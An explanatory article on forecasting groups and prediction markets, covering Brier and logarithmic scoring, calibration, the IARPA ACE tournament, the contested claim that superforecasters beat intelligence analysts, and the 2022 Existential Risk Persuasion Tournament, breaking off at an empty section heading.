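# Forecasting groups as sources for the public, the press and policymakers

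## What is a forecasting group, and why would anyone believe one?

A forecasting group is an organisation that publishes probabilities of future events, such as the chance that a party wins an election or that a war starts before a given date. It may be a company, a research institute, a website open to anyone, a small team of volunteers, or an exchange where people bet. Unusually, these groups ask to be believed because of their earlier forecasts, which anyone can in principle compare with what happened.

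On 2 November 2026, the day before the US midterm elections, the forecasting company Good Judgment Inc. gave the Democrat Josh Turek a 52% chance of winning Iowa's Senate seat. Polymarket, a betting exchange, had him at 43%. Turek won. In *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026), Good Judgment's data team reported an average error of 0.086 for the firm over 16 Senate races, against 0.101 for Polymarket (lower is better). Alaska was still counting votes, and the team assumed Mary Peltola would win there. If Dan Sullivan keeps the seat, the figures become 0.108 and 0.130.

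An editor who had both numbers that Monday, or an official planning for a change of Senate majority, had no result to judge them by. Neither number had a named professor or a government agency behind it, so either of them had reason to ask who had produced the 52% and why it should count.

### Five kinds of group

Good Judgment is a forecasting firm that grew out of the Good Judgment Project, a research team that beat the official control group of a US intelligence tournament by 60% in its first year, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. The project called the most accurate 2% or so of its volunteers "superforecasters", a word the firm now holds as a trademark. The firm's paid services include custom forecasts for client organisations, training, and subscriptions to a set of daily probabilities, according to its *Forecasting Services*.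 It offers banks and funds early odds on events such as a peace deal between Russia and Ukraine. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, estimates that a custom forecast of this kind costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks.

Metaculus is a platform where anyone can register, make forecasts and receive a score. The site combines these forecasts into a "community prediction". Metaculus (2022) announced that it had become a public benefit corporation, an American legal form that lets a company weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. It earns money by running tournaments for clients and hiring out its best forecasters, whom it calls Pro Forecasters. Most participants compete for small prizes. The autumn 2026 Metaculus Cup offers a shared prize pool of $5,000, plus $2,500 if the community beats a guest forecaster, Kiko Llaneras. Philanthropy has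 also been an important source of funding. Open Philanthropy's *Metaculus — Platform Development (2024)* records one grant of $2.75 million.

The Forecasting Research Institute studies forecasting. Its chief scientist is the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who co-led the Good Judgment Project. The institute recruits experts and skilled forecasters, puts questions to them under controlled conditions and publishes the answers. *Announcing the Forecasting Research Institute* described its first big data set, which came from a tournament in which more than 200 people debated and forecast threats to humanity over the next century. Grants pay for the work. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute Science of Forecasting* lists $6.3 million over three years, and its *Forecasting Research Institute — General Support* lists a further $10.08 million in 2025. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting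 Research Institute AI Progress Forecasting Panel* lists a separate award of about $1.07 million for a standing panel of AI experts.

The platform and the institute share a funder, Open Philanthropy, which has paid for forecasting projects since 2015 and files the subject under global catastrophic risks, next to biosecurity and advanced AI. That focus hardly biases a forecast about Iowa, but it probably affects which questions the groups ask. The funding is also less secure than it was. In February 2026 Coefficient Giving, as the grant-maker is now called, stated in its *Request for Proposals* that it was winding down its forecasting fund. Some forecasters would welcome that. *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, written by a forecaster who still ranks eighth on a platform he or she quit, calls the field a solution in search of a problem.

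Samotsvety is a team of about fifteen people, among them a former public-health doctor, a mathematics student and a financial professional. It takes consulting requests and also publishes forecasts on topics it chooses. In October 2024, for instance, seven members estimated the probabilities of catastrophes that would kill more than a million people in a single year. The team's claim to attention is its results on INFER, a forecasting platform that the RAND Corporation runs. Samotsvety's *Team achievements* page lists its relative score for 2021 as −3.259, compared with −0.889 for the next team (lower is better). The members compiled that page themselves, and most of its entries date from 2022 and 2023.

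Kalshi and Polymarket are prediction markets. A typical contract pays one dollar if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not. When the contract on Turek trades at 43 cents, a trader who puts his chance at 52% expects to gain nine cents by buying, and her purchase pushes the price up. The price therefore moves towards the best-informed traders' estimates. Traders fund the markets through fees. In the United States, Kalshi is regulated by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which oversees derivatives.

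The accuracy of a prediction market depends on who trades in it. Works in Progress' *Why prediction markets aren't popular* (2024) argued that prices become accurate only where correcting them is profitable, and that this requires people who trade for other reasons, such as fun, because professionals have little to gain from trading only with each other. The article expected prediction markets to stay small, but they have since grown. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) called this the year they became a multi-billion-dollar industry, and Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* reported millions of American users. The argument about incentives still applies to any contract that few people find exciting. Prices of long-dated contracts can also mislead. If the exchange pays no interest on the stake and a bank pays 4%, a contract certain to pay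 a dollar in five years is worth about 82 cents today, which a naive reader would take for an 82% chance.

### From a question to a score

A forecast can be scored only if its question has a definite answer. Astral Codex Ten's *Suggest Questions For The 2027 ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest* contrasts two questions about heat. Honest people could still disagree in January 2028 about the answer to "Will 2027 be especially hot?", whereas "Will NASA's GISTEMP data rank 2027 as the warmest year on record?" specifies the data set and the test. The second question is also narrower, so a forecast on it gives a health official worried about heat deaths only the odds that 2027 will rank first. Heat could still kill a great many people if the year ranked second.

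Forecasters then enter probabilities, which they can usually revise. Because a year's events are easier to forecast in December than in January, a fair contest has to score everyone's forecasts as they stood at the same moment. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026* ranked people only on their forecasts as of 17 January. A group that wants a single number next combines the entries into an aggregate forecast, for example by taking the median. Samotsvety sometimes takes the geometric mean of the odds. If one member gives 10% (odds of 1 to 9) and another 50% (1 to 1), the result is odds of 1 to 3, or 25%, where a plain average would give 30%.

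After the deadline, the organisers resolve the question, meaning they decide the outcome under rules they wrote in advance. Bad wording can cause problems at this stage, because an event can happen in the ordinary sense of the words and still fail the written test. Astral Codex Ten complains of gamed resolution criteria on both the markets and Metaculus. A forecast gives the probability that the written test will be met, so the rules are worth reading before quoting it.

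The last step is to score the forecast. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It is zero or negative, and closer to zero is better.

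| Stated probability | Brier, event happens | Brier, event does not | Logarithmic, event happens | Logarithmic, event does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | −0.36 | −1.20 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | −0.01 | −4.61 |

The Brier and logarithmic rules differ most in how they penalize confident mistakes. If an event doesn't happen, a 99% forecast gets twice the Brier penalty of a 70% forecast, but nearly four times the logarithmic penalty. A 100% forecast gets a Brier penalty of 1 and an infinite logarithmic penalty. The choice of rule matters a good deal for questions about rare disasters, where the dispute is often between 1% and 0.01%.

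Both rules are "proper", which means that a forecaster gets her best expected score by stating the probability she believes. Suppose she believes the chance is *p* and states *q*. Her expected Brier score is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*². Its slope in *q* is 2(*q* − *p*), so the score is lowest exactly where *q* = *p*. A rule that used the gap between forecast and outcome without squaring it would not be proper, because someone who believed 60% would do best to state 100%.

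In the Senate comparison, Good Judgment gave the winner in Iowa a 52% chance, for a penalty of 0.23, and Polymarket gave 43%, for a penalty of 0.32. That difference accounts for roughly two-fifths of Good Judgment's lead over the 16 races, assuming Peltola wins Alaska. Both did badly in South Carolina, where Good Judgment gave the winner, Annie Andrews, a 30% chance, for a penalty of 0.49. Sixteen races on one night are also far fewer than sixteen separate tests, because the polls tend to miss in the same direction everywhere. Good Judgment gave the Democrats in Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Michigan better chances than Polymarket did, and all four won, which is a small point in its favour.

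A Brier score also means little apart from the questions it covers. Anyone can score well on easy questions, and some sites add the squared gaps for "yes" and "no" together, which doubles every score. A sound comparison requires sources that answered the same questions at the same time.

### Calibration, and what it leaves out

A single 30% forecast isn't proved wrong if the event happens, but readers can check a source's record over many forecasts. A source is calibrated if the events it gives a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Here is an invented source that is perfectly calibrated over 100 questions.

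| Stated probability | Number of questions | Events that happened | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60 | 6 | 10% |
| 30% | 10 | 3 | 30% |
| 70% | 30 | 21 | 70% |

Thirty of the 100 events happened. A second source that knew only this overall average and answered "30%" to every question would also be perfectly calibrated, but it would be useless to anyone who has to tell one case from another. The source in the table has a better Brier score, 0.138 compared with 0.21 for the one that repeats the average. The difference comes entirely from sorting, which means giving high probabilities to the events that go on to happen and low ones to the rest. Coefficient Giving likewise says that a proper score combines calibration with informativeness.

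A badly calibrated source can even be better than a well-calibrated one. A third source might sort the questions exactly as in the table but exaggerate, giving 2% instead of 10% and 95% instead of 70%. Its Brier score would be 0.161, still much better than that of the constant 30% forecast. On the logarithmic score it would be only slightly better (−0.59 against −0.61), because that rule heavily penalizes giving 2% to events that then occur.

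The largest claim of calibration so far comes from a paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports that the paper covered about a million resolved questions and contracts on four platforms, and that events happened about as often as forecast. This is good evidence that the numbers are not arbitrary. But forecasts can be calibrated overall without being calibrated in every area, and the researchers found systematic over- and underestimates in some highly consequential areas, which are the ones an official is most likely to ask about.

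### What the record competes with

People believe most sources for reasons other than a track record. A geologist has a doctorate and publications. A central bank governor holds public office and has some power to make her own predictions come true. An intelligence analyst has access to intercepts, and a statistical agency publishes its method so that others can repeat the calculation. Ministers and doctors are accountable because they can lose their posts or their licences. Each of these gives some reason to expect good judgement, but none measures how often the source has been right.

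Forecasting groups offer that measurement. In *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023), published by the Washington think tank IFP, Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin call a track record a more direct test than a doctorate. They also argue that even if the best expert on a subject beats the average forecaster, an outsider may do better to consult forecasters. The outsider can look up which forecasters are good but cannot do the same for experts, so the real choice is between the best forecaster and an average expert. Yagudin co-leads the forecasting group Samotsvety, so he had an interest in the conclusion. The argument also depends on the outsider being unable to identify the best expert, which is more true in foreign policy than in surgery. Leech and Yagudin exclude highly technical subjects such as research mathematics, where a generalist might not understand the question.

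A record also doesn't make up for everything on the older list. Access was more useful before the invasion of Ukraine. US intelligence was warning of a notable risk from early December 2021, while Metaculus users, as IFP concedes, did not go above 50% until mid-February. A record doesn't provide an explanation either. *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay reposted in October 2026, says that "probabilities carry no authority by themselves". It argues that a tipster at the Kentucky Derby doesn't have to give a reason, but a government that restricts people's freedom because of a forecast does, and the forecaster has to supply it.

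It helps to ask separately whether a source is accurate, whether an outsider can check its accuracy, and whether the audience accepts it, because the answers often differ. Secret intelligence may be accurate, but the public cannot score it. Good Judgment's Senate forecasts did well, but they went to paying subscribers and the firm scored them itself, so everybody else relies largely on its account. Audiences can also accept an inaccurate source. Leech and Yagudin cite the popular pundit Scott Adams, whose record they rate as somewhat worse than a coin flip.

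Forecasting groups commonly face the reverse problem, in which audiences hesitate to accept a good record. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* says that numbers make it easier to weed out charlatans, but this helps only people who are prepared to look at the numbers. Coefficient Giving, after years of funding such records, observes that accuracy alone often fails to convince decision-makers. Samotsvety's *Media mentions* quotes Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, who admires the group for scoring itself, which he calls "really rare institutionally". It also quotes the journalist Dylan Matthews, who says his job would be much easier if the members were senior fellows at something called the Forecasting Research Institute. Instead, he has to tell readers about a group with a vaguely Russian name: "they are good at predicting stuff, I promise,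 they're not scammers".

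## How do forecasting groups build a track record, and do they beat experts?

Matthews had to ask his readers to trust that Samotsvety was skilled. His request assumes that some people consistently forecast better than others and that keeping score is enough to find them, which researchers can test. Most of the evidence comes from one programme, which US intelligence funded from 2011 to 2015. Forecasting groups also cite this programme to support the bolder claim that skilled amateurs beat professional experts, but the evidence for that is much weaker.

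### The tournament of 2011 to 2015

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, wanted better ways of drawing probabilities from a crowd. It had five university teams compete in a programme called Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE). According to *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (2021), each team built its own platform and asked its forecasters the same questions about events a few weeks to several months ahead. One question was whether Silvio Berlusconi would lose office in Italy before 1 January 2012. Schoemaker and Tetlock (2016), in *Superforecasting*, count more than 25,000 forecasters and well over a million predictions over four years.

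The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock led with the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won the tournament. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) covers the project's first two years and 199 questions. Of the 2,246 people who started the first year, 653 traded in a prediction market and the rest stated probabilities directly in a prediction poll. Entrants needed a university degree and had to take about two hours of psychological and political tests. They did not forecast for a living, but Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) found them more intelligent and more knowledgeable about politics than the general population. Anyone who answered at least 25 questions received $150 at the end of the first year regardless of accuracy, which was rewarded only with a place on a leaderboard.

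The researchers assigned volunteers to conditions at random, so they could tell what caused an improvement. Some volunteers got 45 minutes of training in probability, which taught them to look for reference classes, average whatever polls, models and expert estimates they could find, and watch for overconfidence. Others got training in imagining scenarios, which helped less, and a third group got no training. The researchers also varied how much the volunteers interacted. Some worked alone, some worked alone but could see the distribution of the crowd's forecasts, and some debated in online teams of up to 25.

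The table gives average Brier scores from the second year, for questions that stayed open at least a month. Mellers and colleagues used the doubled scale, which runs from 0 to 2, so a 50% forecast on a yes-or-no question scores 0.5.

| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
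| Team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecaster teams | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Three-quarters of an hour of training lowered the penalty of people working alone by about 8%, which is a lot for so little time. AI Impacts reports that training helped in all four years, but that only one part of it, the use of comparison classes, had a statistically significant association with better forecasts. Working in teams made a bigger difference. Untrained people in teams had penalties 17% lower than untrained people working alone in the first week, and 38% lower in the last. This went against a respectable theory that people should forecast separately so that their errors cancel out. Team members shared news and reasons, and those who commented more were somewhat more accurate.

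### Did the best stay the best?

At the end of the first year, the researchers took the five most accurate people from each of the twelve experimental conditions and put these sixty "superforecasters" into five teams of twelve. Their scores did not slip back towards the average, as would be expected if their success had been luck. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that they beat every other group by a wide margin in the second year and again in the third.

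According to AI Impacts, about 70% of superforecasters, the top 2% of forecasters, kept their status from one year to the next. If rankings depended only on luck, about 2% would have done so. Among all forecasters, the correlation between one year's accuracy and the next was 0.65.

The superforecasters' steady group average is weaker evidence of skill than it looks, because the researchers had also put them all in teams with other top performers. There was no comparison group of similar forecasters outside those teams, so better teammates may have offset a decline in some superforecasters' accuracy. Mellers and colleagues concluded only that political forecasting was "at least somewhat skill based", and the 0.65 correlation supports that conclusion without the elite teams' results.

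Superforecasters also worked harder, making an average of 7.8 forecasts per question against 1.6 in ordinary teams, and answering 95 questions a year against 61. Each score was an average over all the days a question stayed open, so forecasters gained by revising as news came in. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019), a later review of all four years, names frequent updating as the strongest behavioural predictor of accuracy. Even confident forecasters had reason to update, because forecasts of 100% made in the first fifth of the time a question was open were right only about 70% of the time.

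Another part of the advantage is consistency. The blog Entropic Thoughts summarises a paper that splits the improvement into less bias (leaning too high or too low), better information, and less noise (scatter unrelated to the outcome). The average penalty was 0.21 for untrained individuals and 0.08 for superforecasters, on a scale where a forecast of 50% gets 0.25, and about three-fifths of the difference came from reduced noise. Superforecasters' fine distinctions also carried information, since their scores got significantly worse when the project's researchers rounded their forecasts to the nearest 10%.

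Superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than regular forecasters looking 100 days ahead, according to Tetlock's book on the project, as quoted by AI Impacts. *How much better can we get*, a set of slides by Tetlock, reports that superforecaster teams were as accurate at 400 days as regular forecasters were at 150. Both comparisons must rest on a minority of the questions, since in the first two years the average question stayed open for 102 days and the longest for 418. The table above shows a more modest advantage, with superforecasters scoring 0.25 in the first week of a question, about the same as people working alone in the last week. That comparison is approximate because people chose which questions to answer, but the superforecasters' overall lead held when the researchers compared scores question by question.

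### What the formula added

IARPA scored each team on its combined forecast, and the Good Judgment Project put a lot of effort into combining its members' forecasts well. Suppose two people start from even odds, and each finds a different piece of evidence that moves her to 70%, or odds of 7 to 3. The average of their forecasts is also 70%, which doesn't account for their having different evidence. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, someone who had both would multiply the odds to get 49 to 9, or about 84%.

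The project's formula corrected for this. It took the geometric mean of the odds, as Samotsvety does, and raised it to a power that the researchers estimated from the data. A power of 2 turns 70% into 84%. Forecasters call this push towards 0 or 100% "extremizing". A power of 1 leaves the forecast unchanged, which is right if everyone has the same information. The formula also gave less weight to old forecasts and more to people with a record of accuracy or effort. According to the 2019 review, it beat the simple average of a control group by as much as 60%.

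By Tetlock's figures, the project beat IARPA's official control group by 78% in its second year and rival universities by 30% to 70% over the tournament. Luckbox's *The Superforecasters* reports that IARPA stopped funding the other university teams after that second year. The winning forecasts came from a combination of training, teams, selection and the arithmetic used to combine forecasts, though people often credit a few gifted amateurs. Even *Superforecasters* (Karvetski, 2021), a white paper from the firm that sells these amateurs' forecasts, calls them "a winning component" of the project. A newspaper that averages the guesses of twenty clever readers is using only one part of the method and shouldn't expect the same margin.

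### The 30% claim

On 1 November 2013 the columnist David Ignatius, citing a participant in the project, wrote in the *Washington Post* that the top forecasters had done about 30% better than the average for intelligence analysts who could read intercepts and other secret data. The figure became the best-known fact about superforecasting because it suggested that people with a search engine could beat analysts with secret intelligence, which might lead a minister to question the value of collecting it.

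In their IFP article, Leech and Yagudin traced the claim to an unpublished study whose lead author was Seth Goldstein, the IARPA official who managed the programme. They had set out the details a year earlier in a review published through their consultancy, Arb, *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022). Goldstein's team used 139 questions that ran from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014. They compared forecasts from the Intelligence Community Prediction Market, where analysts traded on a classified network, with those from the Good Judgment Project's best formula. The project's average penalty was 0.15, about 35% lower than the analysts' 0.23.

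The two sides differed in how they combined forecasts as well as in who made them. The analysts' forecast was the price in a market with little trading. The project averaged recent forecasts, weighted by each person's past accuracy, expertise and test results, then extremized the average by moving it closer to 0% or 100%. Goldstein's team had tried about twenty such methods and picked this one after seeing the results, although several others came within 2% of it.

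Leech and Yagudin also made a fairer comparison, between the analysts' prediction market and one the project had run with its volunteers. The volunteers' advantage shrank to about 10% and was not statistically significant. That doesn't prove the two groups were equal, since 139 questions may be too few to detect a small advantage. The plain average of the volunteers' forecasts was notably worse than the analysts' market. So whether the volunteers did worse than the analysts, about as well or much better depended on how their forecasts were combined.

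Good Judgment's chief executive, Warren Hatch, raised a different objection to the review on 8 March 2022, replying that it was difficult to draw conclusions "when most of the research cited doesn't in fact include Superforecasters". He had a point, because studies without superforecasters can't show that superforecasters fail to beat experts. The winning formula in Goldstein's study drew on thousands of ordinary forecasters and a few dozen superforecasters, and on 14 March Yagudin added a correction saying that the study had no pool made up only of superforecasters. The lack of such a pool also leaves the 30% claim without direct support, although the project's own researchers had repeated it in 2017 as a result about superforecasters.

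Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, two Good Judgment executives, later conceded that the firm's website had added to the confusion and that there are no data directly comparing superforecasters with the analysts. They argued indirectly that in the tournament's fourth year, superforecasters had their own market, which did not differ significantly in accuracy from the formula that had beaten the analysts by 34.7% the year before. This argument relies on combining results from two different years and on taking the lack of a significant difference to mean equal accuracy. They also noted that fewer than a fifth of the 139 questions had closed when Ignatius published, so he may have used older figures, which nobody outside has checked.

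A second indirect argument comes from Tetlock's own numbers. Superforecaster teams beat the project's prediction market by 15% to 30%, and that market was about as accurate as the analysts' market. Superforecasters were therefore probably more accurate than the analysts, but this again compares a pooled poll with a market, and nobody tested the two groups directly against each other.

It is also unclear whether the analysts in that market were experts on what they forecast. Christian Ruhl, who had co-written a paper on the subject, commented on the Arb review that a specialist on the Horn of Africa might have been guessing the price of the rouble for fun. On the other hand, *Too soon to tell* (Mandel, 2019) argues that the analysts had volunteered for the market and may have been better at forecasting than their colleagues. Given these doubts, journalists should not print the claim "30% better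 than the CIA".

### Experts outside intelligence

Tetlock's earlier book, *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), is the usual source for the idea that experts do hardly better than chance. Leech found that the "dilettantes" in its main experiment were people with doorates forecasting outside their own area, although readers often remember the book as showing that well-informed generalists match specialists. Undergraduates did far worse than both the dilettantes and the specialists. The book is good evidence that a specialist in one region gains little over a specialist in another, but much weaker evidence on whether a layperson with a talent for probabilities could replace them both.

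The most direct comparisons come from medicine. IFP describes a project in which the forecasting company Hypermind tracked experts and experienced forecasters on 217 infectious disease problems. The experienced forecasters were 3% more accurate than the expert average, and people with both backgrounds did best. All the experts had chosen to take part in a forecasting exercise, so the gap might be larger with ordinary experts. A literature search by technicalities and colleagues found only one study that compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, an unpublished extension of earlier work. It also found an advantage of about 3% for the forecasters.

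Leech and Yagudin estimate that the best forecasters have an advantage of 10% or more over experts with no training in probability. That seems reasonable for politics and perhaps epidemics, though many of the studies behind such estimates compare groups that differed in size, answered different questions or updated their forecasts a different number of times. The finding that experts improve when they learn to forecast may be more useful in practice, since a health ministry, for example, already has epidemiologists.

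### Two tests in public: COVID-19 and Ukraine

During the pandemic, Metaculus users as a whole beat a panel of experts at forecasting how many cases and deaths the United States would have by given dates. This is better evidence than the site's best-known success, an anonymous user's early warning about the pandemic. By IFP's account, that warning was one of the earliest, and it came when many public health experts and journalists were ignoring or playing down the danger. But a platform with thousands of users will often have somebody who is early, and an official reading the site at the time could not have known which user to believe.

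Forecasters did less well on Russia's invasion of Ukraine. On 11 December 2021, Metaculus opened a question on whether Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. The penalties in the table are on the 0-to-1 scale.

| Date | Community prediction | Brier penalty for that day |
|---|---|---|
| 15 December 2021 | 34% | 0.44 |
| 28 January 2022 | 45% | 0.30 |
| 11 February 2022 | 70% | 0.09 |

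Russia invaded on 24 February. Someone who had answered 50% every day would have received a penalty of 0.25, so the crowd did worse than that for at least the first seven weeks or so. Its forecast jumped to 70% in a single night, which suggests that forecasters were reacting to public news rather than anticipating it. On 18 February, days before the battle for Kyiv began, they still gave only a 15% chance that Russian troops would enter the city.

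It is hard to say how far ahead US intelligence was in December, because "notable" can't be scored and a 34% chance of a major war in Europe is surely notable too. The difference was clearer by February, after the official warning had risen to "very high". Secret information helped in this case, so the 30% claim should not be taken to mean that it doesn't. The crowd still did better than some of the press. On 9 February, Al Jazeera ran an article with a headline flatly denying that Russia would invade. A reader who had checked Metaculus that week would have been less surprised by the invasion.

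One war and one pandemic are too few to settle whether the platform is reliable, but they show where such a crowd probably gets its knowledge. Metaculus users read public data, so they did well on case counts that anyone could download and badly on a decision that a few men in Moscow kept secret.

### How other groups earn a record

Few organisations could repeat ACE. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) advise organisers who can afford it to start with thousands of forecasters, ask at least 100 questions that close within six to nine months, and then keep the top 2%, but most groups need a cheaper method.

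Small teams can build a track record by entering tournaments run by others, as Samotsvety did on INFER. A tournament score usually measures a team against the rest of the field, so a team can win by a wide margin because it is very good or because its opponents are weak. Being designated a "top forecaster" doesn't guarantee a win either. In the CSET-Foretell tournament, a team that included Yagudin finished with a relative score four times better than that of a team of forecasters with that designation.

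Platforms publish scores for their users, and traders point to their profits. Profits are hard to fake, but they depend on the size of the bet as well as on judgement. A trader who bought 10,000 contracts on Josh Turek at 43 cents made $5,700 on election night, before fees, from one correct opinion. Forecasters whose estimates matched the market price all year made nothing, however accurate they were.

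### Checking a published record

The first thing to check in a track record is who chose the questions, because a group that picks its own can choose mostly questions whose answers are nearly certain. IARPA chose the questions in ACE, and AI Impacts notes that sensible forecasts for them lay between 10% and 90%.

One quick way to check whether a good score reflects easy questions is to work out which probabilities would produce it. A calibrated source that gives an event probability *p* has an expected Brier penalty of *p*(1 − *p*), so forecasts of about 4% or 96% would produce an average penalty of about 0.04. Arb's reviewers used this test on InTrade, a defunct betting exchange, whose score in one study was so good that they suspected easy questions or luck. Another check is to compare a forecaster's score with that of a simple rule. The US Supreme Court has historically reversed about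 70% of the decisions it reviews. In a term when it reversed 80%, a person who said "70%" every time would have scored 0.17, so a forecaster of the court would need a lower score than that to show skill.

A track record is also more reliable if it includes every forecast. A team that made 200 forecasts and shows only its best 40 can look superb, and so can a firm that tests twenty formulas and reports only the best one. Records that groups compile themselves, like Samotsvety's and Good Judgment's, may well be complete, but a score from a tournament organiser is stronger evidence. The record should also belong to the people making the forecast. A figure from the 2013 Good Judgment Project, which had thousands of volunteers, is only indirect evidence about a dozen people a client hires today.

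Any forecasting record can be made to look good by the choice of opponent, as with the 30% claim, or by the timing of the forecasts. A source that revises its forecast every day will usually beat a report written in March because it has newer information, even if its forecasters are no more skilled. A contest between people and an AI forecaster that updates hourly has the same flaw.

The way a group averages scores over time can distort its forecasts. The Good Judgment Project averaged each poll forecaster's penalties over the days a question was open. On a question that closes after 100 days, or sooner if the event happens, the first day's forecast makes up half the score if the event happens on the second day, but only a hundredth if it never happens. A forecaster who understood this would state a higher probability than she believed, so the Brier rule is no longer proper when averaged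 this way.

Luck is the hardest thing to rule out. If 1,000 people answer ten yes-or-no questions by tossing coins, at least one of them will probably get all ten right. Skilled people can also have bad luck. In September 2011 the Good Judgment Project asked whether a clash involving government forces would kill anyone in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. Its best forecasters began at about 20%, the usual rate for a period of that length, and sensibly lowered the figure as the weeks went by. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. The trained teams scored 1.44 on that question, where 2 is the worst possible score, while untrained people working alone scored 1.31. Over 199 questions, the trained teams did better. A group that advertises one first place should be able to say how many questions the contest covered and where the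 same people finished the following year.

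## How well have forecasting groups predicted AI?

The records described so far come mostly from politics, where questions usually closed within a year and forecasters could often look up how frequently similar events had happened. AI offers fewer precedents. Forecasters have still made predictions about it that can be scored, and on several well-known AI tests they expected much less progress than developers achieved. Most of the evidence comes from two projects of the Forecasting Research Institute, a tournament in 2022 and a monthly panel that started in 2025.

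### The tournament of 2022

Three months before the tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments are badly suited to existential risks, threats that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Someone who gives a 1% chance of human extinction by 2100 may have to wait until 2100 for a score. It is also hard to find earlier events that would show whether the forecast is on track.

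The institute tried to get around this with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. It included 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. (Some of the institute's posts swap these two numbers.) The organisers asked 172 questions, some about the next two years and others about 2030, 2050 or 2100. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, participants went through four stages of forecasting and discussion. They explained their forecasts, commented on what their teammates had written, and could revise their numbers until 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

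The organisers rewarded accuracy and also offered bonuses to people who wrote persuasive arguments and correctly guessed what other participants would predict. The organisers could score these guesses immediately, even on questions about 2100. The institute wanted to know whether people who are good at these guesses also make reliable long-range forecasts.

The table gives the median forecasts for 2100. A catastrophe here means that at least a tenth of the people alive at the start of a five-year period die by its end.

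| Event by 2100 | Median superforecaster | Median expert |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% (AI experts) |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that superforecasters and subject experts were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. This is true in percentage points, but for extinction the ratios were similar. AI experts gave AI about eight times the superforecasters' probability, and nuclear experts gave nuclear war more than seven times (0.55% against 0.074%). People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for engineered diseases and nuclear weapons, so the disagreement seems to come partly from general views of how dangerous the world is and only partly from what people know about AI.

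### Why nobody changed their mind

The organisers hoped the two sides would learn from each other, but neither moved much after four months of argument, even though participants could earn money for persuading others. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, call this puzzling if the participants were weighing evidence methodically. They think it more likely that people looked for evidence that confirmed their views, since they would not soon be proved wrong about 2100. As support, they note that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. These participants also overestimated how worried everybody else was.

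Participants who commented on the announcement gave a more mundane explanation, that the format made proper discussion difficult. One had spent about 90 minutes on the initial forecast for a single question about pandemics. Feedback often took more than a week to arrive, and by then this person had forgotten the details. The team consisted of a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Another participant had wanted to set up calls to work through the disagreements. Among the experts, 51% dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. These accounts are compatible with the researchers' explanation, but they make the result weaker evidence that argument can't resolve the disagreement.

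The experts were also an unusual group. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of effective altruists, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Members of this movement try to do as much good as possible with their money and time, and many consider AI one of the greatest threats to humanity. People who agree to spend months debating human extinction are also likely to take the possibility seriously. The 3% figure should therefore not be quoted as the view of AI researchers in general.

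Estimates of very small probabilities also depend heavily on how the question is asked. When the institute asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When it asked for the answer as "1 in" some number and gave examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million. An institute employee thought that the wording had probably affected the tournament's participants less, but did not say how much less. This is plausible, since superforecasters are used to probabilities and most of the experts already had a view, but the organisers had not tested it. Even a small fraction of the public's shift would be much larger than the roughly eightfold gap between 0.38% and 3%.

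### What had happened by 2025

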